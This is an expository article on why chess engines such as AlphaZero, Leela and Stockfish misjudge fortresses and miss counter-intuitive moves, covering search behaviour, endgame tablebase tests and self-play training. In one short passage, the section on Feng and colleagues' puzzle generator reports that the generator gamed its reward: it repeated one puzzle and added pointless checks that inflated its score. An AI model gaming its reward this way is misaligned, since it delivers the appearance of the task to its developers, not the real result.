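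These results can be roughly compared with those from the Penrose set, where an engine fails if its value is off by more than 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.5 on Leela's scale. When two values should be equal, at least one is certain to be that far off only if they differ by more than 1.0 on Leela's scale. In every check, this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 positions. AlphaZero failed on 29 of the 53 positions in the Penrose set.

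The real gap is smaller than those figures suggest, because the checks miss errors that are the same for both positions in a pair. Komodo and Houdini would probably have passed during most of Cloutier's test on Penrose's 2017 position, because their scores before and after each king move were wrong by about the same amount, the value of several queens.

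## What does search add to the network's first judgement?

AlphaZero plays about 1000 Elo weaker when it picks its moves from the policy alone, according to Zahavy and colleagues. A player rated 1000 points below an opponent is expected to score about three points in a thousand games, so the network by itself would hardly ever draw against the full engine. The policy alone is still strong by human standards. A bot that plays Leela's moves this way has held ratings above 2600 on Lichess, though that site uses its own rating scale.

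Part of the policy's strength may come from calculation inside the network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela network as it chose moves without search. They overwrote the network's internal signals for one square at a time and measured how much its choice changed. Overwriting the signals for squares that matter only later in the best line had an unusually large effect. A simple classifier trained on the internal signals also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line. In a 2025 follow-up, Diogo Cruz reported that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varied a lot between positions. Seven moves is enough for a short combination, but a draw under the fifty-move rule can be 100 half-moves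 away.

### Endgames with known answers

Tablebases allow a clean comparison of policy and search because they show whether a move keeps the result. Haque's University of Alberta thesis, *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), tested Leela on endgames with three, four and five pieces, counting the kings. A mistake was any move that turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win counted as correct. The test left out positions where every legal move leads to the same result.

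For three and four pieces, Haque tested every remaining position in nine endgames, about 20.7 million positions. For five pieces, Haque used a 1 percent sample of one difficult endgame (king, queen and rook against king and queen), which left 830,716 positions. The table gives the percentage of positions in which Leela made a mistake.

| Simulations | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
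| None (policy alone) | 0.0092 | 0.2306 | 1.8573 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.0857 |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012 | 0.0516 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0278 |

With four pieces on the board, the policy alone made a mistake in about one in 430 positions. A search of 1,600 simulations reduced that to about one in 230,000, a factor of more than 500. With five pieces, the same search reduced errors by a factor of 67. Some of that difference may come from the choice of endgame rather than the extra piece, since the five-piece results cover only one endgame.

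A good network mattered more than a search of this size. *On the Road to Perfection?*, a conference paper by Haque, Wei and Müller with the same title as the thesis, compared this network with one that had gone through only 60 updates from random weights. The weaker network's policy failed in 10 percent of the four-piece positions. A search of 400 simulations lowered that to 0.8 percent, but the strong network failed in 0.23 percent without any search. Even with 1,600 simulations, the weaker network still failed in 0.39 percent.

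An example from the paper shows how search usually repairs a mistake. Each side has a king and a queen. Black can give check from g1, which wins, or from a1, which only draws. The policy slightly favoured the drawing check, at 0.107 to 0.097, but the network correctly valued the position after the winning check more highly, at +0.35 to +0.01. Once the search had looked one move ahead, it needed only a few simulations to switch to the winning check.

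Haque measured the difficulty of a choice by its decision depth. In a won position, this is the number of half-moves to mate with best play. In a drawn one, it is the length of the longest mate that a wrong move would allow. Haque, Husna and colleagues reported in the talk *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that a small search removed all errors at depths below 35. According to the thesis, however, a few errors remained at shallow depths in two of the endgames.

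The engine can still find the right move when the result is distant, though. In the longest win of the five-piece endgame, mate is 131 half-moves away. Leela's policy chose a winning king move, and so did the search at every point. No search could have reached the mate, but the network already gave the highest value to the position after the right move.

Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two engines on another selection of endgames, again with a 1 percent sample for five pieces. Stockfish's network only evaluates positions, so its "policy" here presumably means the move it picks without searching further. Their counts give these error rates, in percent:

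| Pieces | Leela without search | Stockfish without search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Four | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Five | 1.69 | 1.63 |

Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2850, so these figures don't describe either one at full strength. They also kept positions in which no move could be wrong, which makes their percentages hard to compare with Haque's. The errors again increase with the number of pieces. In four sets where the engines had differed clearly, both made far fewer mistakes when allowed to search 400 positions, and Leela kept a smaller lead.

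### When search spoils a correct move

Search can also replace a good move with a bad one. Haque's clearest example is a race between two pawns, with White to move:

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  .  .  .  .  .  .  p  .
6  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
3  K  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2  .  .  .  P  .  .  .  .
1  .  k  .  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
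```

White wins by pushing the pawn to d4. Moving the king to b3 only draws. The network's two outputs disagree about which is better:

| Move | True result | Policy | Value after the move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pawn to d4 | Win | 0.356 | +0.105 |
| King to b3 | Draw | 0.348 | +0.146 |

Without search, Leela plays d4 because its policy probability is slightly higher. With 400, 800 or 1,600 simulations, it plays the king move.

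The selection formula explains the change. Suppose the search has run 400 simulations and visited each of these moves 140 times, with $C$ at 1.5 as in the earlier example. The difference in policy then adds

$$1.5 \times (0.3563 - 0.3480) \times \frac{\sqrt{400}}{141} \approx 0.002$$

to the total for d4. The king move starts with an advantage of 0.04 in value, about twenty times as much. As the visits accumulate, the bonus from the policy shrinks further, while the average value keeps its full weight. Haque concludes that the value, not the policy, steers a long search.

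Search recovers the right move because the values change deeper in the tree. After d4 both pawns advance, and White queens on d8 just before Black queens on g1. White then checks from d3, c3 and a1. The last check attacks the king on d1 with Black's queen behind it on the same rank, so the king has to move aside and White takes the queen.

That check is the fifteenth half-move of the line. The network rates the early positions close to a draw, but from the check on a1 onward it gives White more than +0.99. The search began to reach those later positions after about 2,200 simulations, and Leela played d4 from about 2,700 onward.

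Search took far longer to settle on a winning move in another position, where White has a queen and a rook against a queen and Black is giving check. The policy correctly chooses to block the check with the rook. The search chose the same move for 36 simulations, then switched to king moves that only draw. It didn't switch to a different winning move until it had run 80,187 simulations, about 100 times the 800 per move that Leela uses in training.

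Such cases are rare. Haque lists 19 four-piece positions, out of more than 20 million, in which the policy is right and all three searches are wrong. The five-piece sample has 27. But only 89 mistakes of any kind remained in the four-piece endgames after 1,600 simulations, so the search itself had introduced about a fifth of them.

### AlphaZero on the two Penrose positions

In the pawn race, the search eventually reached positions that the network could judge correctly. This never happens in the two Penrose positions, because neither side ever makes progress. Zahavy and colleagues charted AlphaZero's policy, raw values and searched values for both positions. The table shows the result AlphaZero predicted for White when White makes a king move that keeps the draw.

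| Position | Raw value | Searched value | True result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White has two legal moves | Win | Draw | Draw |
| Penrose's 2017 position | Win | Loss | Draw |

Search corrected the error in one position and replaced it with the opposite error in the other. The policy didn't help in the 2017 position because it spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, giving each of White's three losing moves the same weight as each of the four safe ones.

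Before any search, the network wrongly predicts that White will win both positions, although White is 12 points of material behind in one and 29 in the other. An engine that only counted material would have made the opposite mistake and predicted that Black would win both.

The network probably did misjudge this position, which is unlike its usual ones, though a sign error in the chart could also produce the odd prediction. The network gives its value for the player to move, who is Black after White's move. If nobody had flipped the sign, an advantage for Black would look like a win for White. But the same chart includes an AlphaZero trained on these puzzles, and its raw values correctly show White's losing moves as losses. With the wrong sign, they would have appeared as wins.

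Zahavy and colleagues produced these charts with a version of AlphaZero trained for less than a day instead of a week. They describe it as significantly weaker, so the values may not hold for AlphaZero at full strength.

In the position with two legal moves, a searched value near 0 can mean that many simulations ended in an actual draw, or that the network favoured White in some positions and Black in others and the errors cancelled. In the second case, the engine would have the right score without having recognised the fortress. Zahavy and colleagues don't distinguish between the two.

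Their chart of a puzzle from the Challenge set shows search damaging a correct value. White can draw only by capturing on a2 with the knight. The network gave that move a high probability and correctly valued it as a draw, but it valued the alternatives as wins. After the search, AlphaZero predicted that every move was equally likely to lose. Search had corrected the values of the alternatives but made the value of the drawing move wrong.

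At White's next decision in the chart, the only good move is king to c1. If Black then promotes the a2 pawn, White locks the position with a bishop on b1. The network's raw value for every legal move was a win, and AlphaZero chose a wrong one.

### Why the average stays wrong

Simulations that end in a draw under the rules contribute exactly 0 to a move's average. If they make up a share $f$ of the total and the network gives the rest an average value of $w$, the searched value is

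$$Q = (1 - f)\,w$$

Suppose the network rates White's prospects in a fortress at −0.9. If one simulation in a hundred reaches a real draw, the average only improves to −0.89. About 44 percent of the simulations would have to end in a draw to lift the average above −0.5, the lenient pass mark for a draw on the Penrose set. The average could also rise if the network's own values improved further down the tree, as they did in the pawn race. But a fortress looks much the same after 20 or 40 half-moves, so the network's values probably won't improve much there.

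The search could reach a draw by repetition within eight half-moves, but only if both sides repeat their moves. On Black's turns in the tree, the selection formula favours moves with a high average score for Black. A repetition scores 0, while any other bishop move appears to be worth +0.9, so the search soon chooses other moves for Black most of the time.

White can't force a repetition either. The three black bishops in Penrose's 2017 position have 2,600 possible arrangements, and Black needs only 50 moves to reach the fifty-move limit. Black therefore always has another move that doesn't repeat the position.

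That leaves the half-move clock, which has to reach 100. For a rough count, give White five king moves and Black 25 bishop moves at each turn. One move by each side can then go 5 × 25 = 125 ways, and 50 moves by each side can go

$$125^{50} \approx 10^{105}$$

ways. Using the four safe king moves and 19 bishop moves available at the start would lower this to about 10<sup>94</sup>, which makes no practical difference. The longest searches in Zahavy and colleagues' tests ran 10<sup>8</sup> simulations. That is enough to cover every line for three moves by each side, but not for four.

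AlphaZero's search doesn't normally cover every line. In a mating attack, one move soon has a better average value than the others, and the search can follow it a long way. In a fortress, the moves tend to have similar averages. When the averages are all the same, the formula divides the visits in proportion to the policy. If the policy is also even, as it was in the 2017 position, the search tree grows wide and stays shallow.

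A shallow tree also makes the half-move clock less useful to the network. The clock is one of the network's inputs, so the network could in principle learn to lower its estimates as a draw approaches. But if most of the positions it evaluates are only six or eight half-moves deep, the clock still reads about six or eight, and the draw seems far away.

The problem need not be as hard as the number of lines suggests. By the earlier count, the king and bishops have at most 62,400 arrangements in White's defence. Storing each arrangement with each of the 100 clock values would take about 6.2 million entries, far fewer than the 100 million simulations AlphaZero ran. A program could work backwards from the draw at clock value 100 and confirm that Black never wins. This shortcut isn't available in an ordinary search tree, which puts every order of moves on a separate branch even when the pieces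 end up on the same squares.

Search can fail even when the network's errors differ from position to position. In the 2017 position, the raw value was a win for White and the searched value was a loss, so the network must have judged many later positions very differently from the first ones. Silver and colleagues expected errors to balance out when averaged over a large search tree, but here they favoured Black overall, so averaging didn't remove them.

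Alpha-beta engines don't average, but they have the same problem. If Black is about 28 pawns ahead at the end of every line, the score at the root will be about −28. This happened in the TalkChess test, where even the deepest search stopped 37 half-moves short of the draw.

### What ten times more time achieves

More time can reverse an engine's evaluation when the position contains a line it missed at first. Before the eighth game of the 2004 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik prepared a line that his engine initially rated as winning for him. His opponent, Peter Leko, let an engine calculate longer and found that Leko's mating attack would succeed.

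Zahavy and colleagues tested the effect of thinking time by giving Stockfish and Crystal 2 minutes a move and then 20. Each cell shows the score at 2 minutes followed by the score at 20, in percent.

| Engine | Penrose set | Challenge set | Hard Talkchess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4 → 32.2 | 34.7 → 46.7 | 56.7 → 73.9 |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3 → 56.6 | 46.7 → 51.3 | 79.6 → 87.6 |
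| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5 → 58.5 | 51.8 → 53.3 | 81.5 → 87.6 |

Stockfish 8 fits the explanation well. It gained 17 points on Hard Talkchess, where it had to find moves. On the Penrose set it gained less than 2 points, or about one position, while Crystal gained about two positions.

Stockfish 15 fits this pattern less well. It gained 14 points on the Penrose set, or seven to eight positions, and improved less on the other two. Zahavy and colleagues don't explain why. Some of the positions have so few moving pieces that a longer search might reach the end of the count. Stockfish 15 may also have rated several draws just outside the pass mark, so that a small change in its score was enough to pass them. Either way, the result shows that extra time can help an engine evaluate these positions.

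AlphaZero's score on the Penrose set rose from 40.9 percent with one million simulations to 45.3 percent with 100 million, a gain of about two positions. Even this gain may come from more training rather than more search, because the paper's main text pairs the shorter searches with the quickly trained AlphaZero and the longer ones with the fully trained version. However, a caption in the appendix describes both as fully trained. The paper also reports a score of only 3.6 percent for the quickly trained AlphaZero on the same set with one million simulations, and doesn't explain why this differs from the 40.9 percent.

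On Hard Talkchess, the same two versions of AlphaZero scored 32.4 and 66.0 percent. Some combination of search and training doubled the score on puzzles that require finding the right move, but barely changed it on positions that require a correct value.

More search also helps little in some Go positions. Haque and colleagues tested KataGo, an open-source Go engine based on AlphaZero, on endgames that divide into independent regions. An exact solver can find the best move in these endgames by analysing each region separately and combining the results. Increasing KataGo's search from 100 positions to more than 100,000 brought only small and inconsistent improvements across the problems.

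In one Go problem, only one move wins. KataGo's policy gave that move a probability of 10 percent and gave three losing moves 35, 17 and 11 percent. Ten percent is high enough for a long search to consider the move. But after 200,000 positions, KataGo was still switching between the three losing moves, and it estimated the chance of winning at 30 to 34 percent, although the position is a certain win. The exact solver succeeds because it uses the walls between the regions, much as Muller proposed treating the locked pieces in Penrose's position as fixed parts of the board.

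## Why do engines overlook the decisive move in some puzzles?

Chess engines can overlook a winning move that looks like a blunder, much as KataGo did in the Go endgame. This differs from misjudging a fortress because, if the right line ends in checkmate, the engine will evaluate the final position correctly once it gets there. It misses the win because too little of its search goes to the moves that lead to checkmate.

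### Plaskett's puzzle

The best-studied example is an endgame that the Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created in 1970. It carries the name of the English grandmaster James Plaskett, who showed it in the press room of a 1987 tournament in Brussels. According to Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, it stumped several grandmasters until Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it during a break in the park. The original has a flaw that lets Black avoid mate, though White still wins. Moving a black knight from g5 to h8 repairs it, which gives this position with White to move:

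```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  n
7  .  .  .  P  .  .  .  k
6  n  .  .  K  .  .  .  p
5  .  .  p  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  b  .  .  .  .  N  .
3  .  .  p  .  p  .  P  .
2  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  B  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

White is five points behind but has a pawn one step from promotion. Promoting at once fails, because Black's knight jumps to f7 and attacks the king and the new queen together. The solution starts with two checks and a sacrifice:

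| Move | White | Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Knight to f6, check | King to g7 |
| 2 | Knight to h5, check | King to g6 |
| 3 | Bishop to c2, check | King takes the knight on h5 |
| 4 | Pawn to d8, becoming a queen | Knight to f7, check |
| 5 | King to e6 | Knight takes the queen, check |
| 6 | King to f5 | Pawn to e2 |

The hard move is the third, when White moves the bishop away from d1, where it was protecting the knight on h5. Three moves later White has only a bishop and a pawn against 13 points of material, but Black's king is trapped. White's king covers g4, g5 and g6, White's pawn covers h4, and Black's own pawn stands on h6.

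From here, a bishop check is mate unless Black can block it or capture the bishop. White's bishop goes to e4, threatening mate from f3. Black has to promote the e-pawn to a knight, since a queen on e1 wouldn't guard f3. The bishop then heads for e2 through d5 and c4, so Black has to promote another pawn to a knight on c1 to guard e2. After the bishop moves to b5 and then a4, Black can only delay mate by giving up knights. Stockfish 14 scores the solution as mate in 15.

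### Where Leela's search went

Maharaj and colleagues let Leela search 60 million positions from the repaired puzzle, and it didn't find the mate. Most of the search went to a knight move that wins a pawn on e3. The last row of the table was calculated by subtraction.

| First move | Policy | Share of the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knight takes e3 | 15.8% | 92.5% |
| Knight to f6 (correct) | 7.4% | 7.4% |
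| All other moves | 76.8% | about 0.1% |

The policy alone can't explain this. If all the moves had the same average value, the capture would get about twice as many visits as the check, but it got 12.5 times as many. The other moves together started with more than three quarters of the probability but got almost no visits.

The rest of the difference comes from the values. Suppose the capture's average value exceeds the check's by a gap $d$. In a long search, the sum $Q + U$ becomes nearly equal for both moves. By then the capture's own bonus is tiny, so the check's bonus has to make up the whole gap. Solving for the number of visits to the check gives

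$$n \approx \frac{C\,P\,\sqrt{N}}{d}$$

The next table applies the selection formula to a search of one million simulations, with $C$ still at 1.5. It assumes that the search chooses only between these two moves and that their averages don't change. The last column shows the results if the policy had given the check a tenth of its actual probability.

| Gap in value | Visits to the check at 7.4% | Visits at 0.74% |
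| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 319,000 | 45,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,800 | 1,100 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 110 |

Once the engine estimates that the decisive move is worth less than its preferred move, a tenfold drop in the probability the network assigns to the decisive move cuts its visits by about 90 percent. A tenfold larger gap in estimated value has the same effect, and the two together leave the move with about 1 percent of the visits it would otherwise get. More time helps slowly because visits grow with the square root of the number of simulations, so four times as many simulations only double them.

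The engine will rate the decisive move below the alternatives until its search finds something good behind the move. In Plaskett's puzzle, the search has to get most of the way to the mate, since White looks worse and worse until then. It also has to follow several unlikely White moves in a row. If the right move gets 1 percent of the visits at each of three turns, the shares multiply, and one simulation in a million follows all three.

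The published figures for Leela are not fully consistent. In a list of its five best moves by value, three other moves rank above the check, although those three can have received very little of the search. The list also omits the capture. The size of the real gap is therefore uncertain.

### Starting after the first move

Leela found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions when Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for it. In its original search of 60 million positions, about 4.4 million, or 7.4 percent, came after the correct check. At that share, Leela would have reached 5.5 million such positions after searching about 74 million in total, which makes the original failure look less severe.

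Neglecting the first move therefore made Leela's search 13 or 14 times longer. Even after that move, Leela had to search 5.5 million positions because it still had to find the bishop sacrifice on the third move. In the line it had preferred after the knight check, White promotes the pawn on the third move instead and ends up losing.

Stockfish 14 also missed the solution at first. On the original version of the puzzle, the correct check wasn't among its five best moves after 77 seconds, at depth 30. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it evaluated White as four pawns ahead. On the repaired version, it needed 24 minutes and about 1.9 billion positions to find the mate.

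Maharaj and colleagues attribute the delay to a shortcut called late move reductions. Stockfish sorts the moves in each position by how promising they look and searches the later ones less deeply. A bishop move that abandons a knight probably comes near the end of the list. But Stockfish repeats its search at increasing depth, so it looks further into these later moves each time.

Comparing Leela's 60 million positions with Stockfish's 1.9 billion is misleading because Leela's network takes much longer to evaluate each one. At a 2021 engine tournament where both had powerful hardware, Stockfish examined about 1,080 times as many positions per second as Leela. Maharaj and colleagues used this ratio to estimate that Leela had received 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish in their test.

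With the first move already played, Stockfish examined about 500 million positions before finding the line, while Leela examined 5.5 million. Maharaj and colleagues count this as a strength of Leela. By their own conversion between the two engines' position counts, however, Stockfish used only about a twelfth as much computing as Leela. These results come from one puzzle and 2021 versions of the engines.

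### A sacrifice that builds a fortress

The bishop sacrifice in Rudolph's 1912 study leads to a fortress instead of a mate. White is to move and draw:

```
8  .  .  .  B  .  .  .  .
7  .  r  .  .  p  .  .  .
6  r  .  .  p  .  p  .  .
5  b  k  p  .  P  .  p  .
4  .  p  .  P  .  P  P  p
3  p  .  P  .  .  .  .  P
2  P  P  B  .  K  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

White, already seven points behind, gives up the bishop on c2 by moving it to a4 with check. If Black's king steps to c4 instead of taking it, the bishop checks again from b3 and drives the king back. Once the king takes the bishop, White gives check with four pawn moves in a row, b3, c4, d5 and e6. Black's king has to retreat each time and finally takes White's other bishop, on d8. White then plays f5, which closes the last gap.

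Black is now 13 points ahead, with two extra rooks and an extra bishop. But each of White's eight pawns stands on a light square and blocks a black pawn. Black's bishop moves on dark squares, so it can't attack White's pawns, and Black's own pawns block the rooks from attacking them. White can move the king back and forth behind the pawns until the game is drawn.

An engine can easily calculate this line because it is only 11 half-moves long and Black has almost no choice. Unlike in Plaskett's puzzle, though, the engine must also evaluate the final position correctly once it finds it. If it scores the finished wall by material, the sacrifice looks like a way to lose faster, and further visits only confirm the bad score. The engine doesn't play the move because of the fortress error described in the earlier sections.

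Unlike in Penrose's 2017 position, the error here loses the game, because White can keep both bishops and appear to be only seven points behind. Friedel reported in 2017 that engines playing White chose the wrong plan and lost. A year later, *Achilles heel of Chess engines*, a post on Leela Chess Zero's blog, still listed the position as one computers couldn't solve. Both reports predate Stockfish's neural network.

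### Promoting to the wrong piece

The blog post also includes a study in which White has to promote a pawn to a knight. Players nearly always choose a queen, so normal games contain few examples that would train a policy to favour another piece.

```
8  .  .  .  .  r  .  .  .
7  p  .  p  .  p  P  p  .
6  P  .  P  .  P  .  P  .
5  .  .  .  .  .  K  .  .
4  .  .  .  p  .  .  P  .
3  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  p
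2  .  .  .  P  .  p  p  r
1  .  .  .  R  .  n  k  q
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

White starts by taking the rook on e8 with the f-pawn, which promotes. Black's remaining pieces are stuck in the corner around the king, and White's rook pins the knight on f1 to the king. Black's only legal move is pawn to d3. After that, Black is stalemated unless White's next move leaves Black a legal move.

A queen on e8 can't do this in one move without White releasing the corner. A knight can go straight to f6, where Black has to take it with a pawn. That gives Black's pawns a few more moves, and White uses the time to advance the g-pawn, promote it to another knight and sacrifice that on f6 too. The post presents the position as a win for White but doesn't report how any particular engine handled it.

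### What a narrow search gains

A search that ignores unlikely moves can go much deeper along the others. If every position had 20 legal moves, a search of every line would use up Leela's 60 million positions in about six half-moves. If it considered only two moves in each position, it would reach about 25. In ordinary games most moves that look bad really are bad, so an engine gains more from the extra depth than it loses by occasionally missing a sacrifice.

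Raising $C$, the exploration factor, would send more visits to moves like the knight check, but it would also take visits away from the best-looking moves in every other position, where they are usually more useful. Steingrimsson found that more exploration helped Leela with fortress puzzles, but programmers tune an engine's settings to win games rather than solve puzzles.

Maharaj and colleagues conclude that a broad and efficient search may still be the most robust approach. One puzzle is weak evidence for this, though AlphaZero's low score on the Challenge set also supports it. Stockfish's search isn't really broad, since a program that tried every line could not get anywhere near a mate in 15. Stockfish does better here because it postpones doubtful moves by only a limited amount and examines the rest very fast.

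They also suggest a different kind of search. Tal may have imagined the final mate first and then looked for a way to reach it. A program could likewise predict mating positions and steer its search towards them, although it would still have to check every defence. This account of Tal's thinking is speculative, and they didn't build such a program.

### Measuring how surprising a move is

The time an engine takes to find a move can serve as a measure of how counter-intuitive the move is. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) at DeepMind used this idea to produce new puzzles automatically. They used a short search to approximate intuition and a long search to approximate the truth.

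Their measure depends mainly on the depth at which Stockfish first picks the move it chooses after its longest search. For the repaired Plaskett puzzle, Stockfish 14 didn't find the move until depth 37. A smaller part of the score penalises solutions that begin by capturing a valuable piece, since such moves are easy to notice.

Feng and colleagues chose the weights using 84 positions that people had sorted into counter-intuitive and ordinary ones, then tested the resulting measure on 41 others. They scored each measure by average precision, which equals 1 if every counter-intuitive position ranks above every ordinary one. Their measure scored 0.74 on the test positions, where a random order would score about 0.5.

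Two measures based on how AlphaZero's move probabilities changed during its search scored only 0.44 and 0.47. So on this small test, the moves that AlphaZero's policy underrates weren't especially likely to surprise people.

Feng and colleagues trained a neural network on about 4.4 million Lichess positions to generate puzzles. They then rewarded it for each new position that had a single solution and a high enough counter-intuitiveness score. The share of its positions that met both conditions rose from 0.22 to 2.5 percent, slightly above the 2.1 percent in the Lichess collection.

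The network also learned to exploit the reward. At first it produced the same puzzle repeatedly, which Feng and colleagues prevented by rewarding only positions that differed from earlier ones. Some later puzzles let the defender give a series of pointless checks, which make a position harder for an engine without making the solution more surprising to a person.

Eight players with Lichess ratings of 2000 to 2400 then judged ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3. Every puzzle had already passed the engine's test for counter-intuitiveness.

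| Source | Counter-intuitive | Creative | Fun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated, then chosen by strong players | 2.12 | 2.48 | 2.56 |
| Chess books | 2.05 | 2.39 | 2.22 |
| Generated, chosen automatically | 1.98 | 2.10 | 1.96 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.49 |

Only the generated puzzles that strong players had selected were rated higher than the book puzzles, and their lead in creativity and counter-intuitiveness was smaller than the spread in the ratings. The automatically selected puzzles came third in all three columns. The Lichess puzzles had ranked near the top of their collection by the engine's measure, but the players found them clearly less surprising than the book puzzles.

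Amatzia Avni, a master of chess composition, and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler also reviewed a booklet of the selected puzzles. Feng and colleagues report that all three praised its creativity and originality. Avni and Levitt weren't entirely independent judges, because many of the project's ideas about chess beauty came from their books.

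## Do the errors come from positions that self-play never reaches?

Both kinds of error come from the network, which gives fortresses wrong values and gives low probabilities to decisive moves that look like blunders. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that the network makes these errors because self-play never produced positions like these, so no game result corrected its estimates.

### Why self-play would miss them

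In self-play training, two copies of a strong engine choose which positions to enter. Both avoid moves that look bad, and as they improve, they reach fewer of the positions that weaker play would produce. AlphaZero also stopped varying its moves at random after the first 30. But people use engines to analyse many positions that good players would never reach.

The Penrose positions are especially unlikely to arise. In the one from 2017, Black has three bishops on dark squares. Each side starts with only one, so Black must have promoted at least two pawns to bishops instead of queens. The version with seven such bishops can't arise in any legal game. Black would need six promoted pawns in addition to the five still on the board, but each side starts with only eight.

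Zahavy and colleagues think AlphaZero probably hadn't met such positions in training, but they didn't count how often fortresses or locked pawns appeared in its games. Some simple fortresses, such as the corner draw against a bishop of the wrong colour, probably do occur in self-play.

It also can't matter much whether the network has seen the exact position before. After the opening, nearly every position in a chess game is new, and AlphaZero judges most of them well by applying what it learned from similar ones. But similar-looking positions can have different results. Suppose a network can't tell 1,000 positions apart, and the stronger side won 990 of them and drew ten. The loss is smallest when the network's value equals the average result, so all 1,000 positions get a value of 0.99, including the ten draws.

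This explanation doesn't fit everything, since ordinary AlphaZero's raw value for Penrose's 2017 position favoured White, the side with far less material.

### Rare positions get worse values

Research on other games does connect rarity with error. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position occurred when AlphaZero agents played four board games, not including chess. In Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game with a rotating board, the frequency of the $n$-th most common position followed

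$$S(n) \propto \frac{1}{n^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha$ between about 0.8 and 1.0. If $\alpha$ is 1, the thousandth most common position turns up a thousandth as often as the most common one. So a few opening positions recur constantly, while most positions hardly ever do. In Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, positions that occurred only once in training made up the majority.

Neumann and Gros then compared the networks' values in Connect Four with exact results from a solver. The errors tended to grow as the positions became rarer. Difficulty can't explain this, because the rarer positions were easier. They came later in the game, and the solver needed far less time for them.

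There is some evidence from chess too. Neumann and Gros cite an experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, who trained networks on annotated games between people. The networks did better on puzzles when training sampled every distinct position with equal probability than when it sampled common positions more often.

*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) shows how little AlphaZero explores late in a game. In the paper's Connect Four runs, AlphaZero chose its first ten moves partly at random. The number of distinct positions it visited grew with each move up to the tenth, where the growth abruptly slowed.

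### Starting games from the puzzles

Zahavy and colleagues tested their explanation by adding the missing positions to AlphaZero's training. Half of its games began from the normal starting position, and the other half from a position picked at random from the Penrose and Challenge sets. The sets held about 70 positions, so each one started roughly one game in 140. AlphaZero did not receive the solutions. The researchers used the version that trains in less than a day and scored it using one million simulations per position.

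They then made three more changes, keeping each one as they added the next. The counts in brackets are the simplest fractions that match the published percentages.

| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% (2 of 17) | 3.64% (2 of 55) |
| Half the games start from puzzles | 76.47% (13 of 17) | 96.23% (51 of 53) |
| Also from later positions in the puzzles | 88.23% (15 of 17) | 96.23% (51 of 53) |
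| Also with more random moves | 94.11% (16 of 17) | 96.23% (51 of 53) |
| Also with varied half-move clocks | 94.11% (16 of 17) | 100% (53 of 53) |

Self-play can correct the network's evaluation of a fortress because the rules eventually end the game. Suppose the network gives Black +0.9 in Penrose's 2017 position. Two copies of the engine play it out, neither makes progress, and the fifty-move rule ends the game in a draw. Training then labels every position from that game 0, which moves the network's values towards a draw.

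After this training, AlphaZero's values for the 2017 position were right both before and after search, showing a draw for the safe king moves and a loss for the others. In the Penrose position with two legal moves, the raw value changed from a win for White to a draw. Once the network gives values near 0, their average is also near 0, so the search no longer has to reach the end of the fifty-move count.

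The trained AlphaZero got five more positions right than a program that always answers "draw" would. It made at most two errors, so it must have judged at least five of the seven won or lost positions correctly and hadn't just learned to call everything a draw. But it had trained on these same positions and could have learned each one separately.

### What the three additions did

The puzzles in the Challenge set need several correct moves in a row. If the engine never finds the first move, its games never reach the later positions, and it can't learn how good they are. Zahavy and colleagues therefore also started games from positions partway through the solutions, and the engine solved two more puzzles. Similarly, Leela found the mate in Plaskett's puzzle much sooner once someone had played the first move for it.

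It also reveals part of the solution. The engine isn't told which move leads to the later position, but it practises from that position only because someone who knew the solution chose it. The score of 76.47 percent is therefore the best measure of what AlphaZero learned from the puzzle positions alone.

For the second addition, the engine picked its first 15 moves of a game at random, favouring moves that its search had visited more often. It could then play a good move that it would normally have rejected. With this change, it solved one more puzzle, and one remained unsolved.

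The third addition was to start some of the games from each puzzle with the half-move clock, which is used for the fifty-move rule, at 20, 40, 60 or 80 instead of always at 0. AlphaZero then got the last two Penrose positions right. Zahavy and colleagues expected the higher starting values to make it easier to learn that a position leads to a draw. With the clock at 80, neither side has to hold out for more than 20 half-moves. There is less time for a blunder, so more of the games probably end with the correct result.

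Each addition changed the scores by only one or two positions, and differences that small might arise by chance between training runs. The explanations are plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for them.

### Figures that don't match

The baseline of 3.64 percent is hard to trust, because the same paper reports about 41 percent for AlphaZero with the same number of simulations. The figures for the Challenge set conflict in a similar way, with 11.76 percent in one place and 28.89 percent elsewhere. Training may explain the difference, but the difference is very large.

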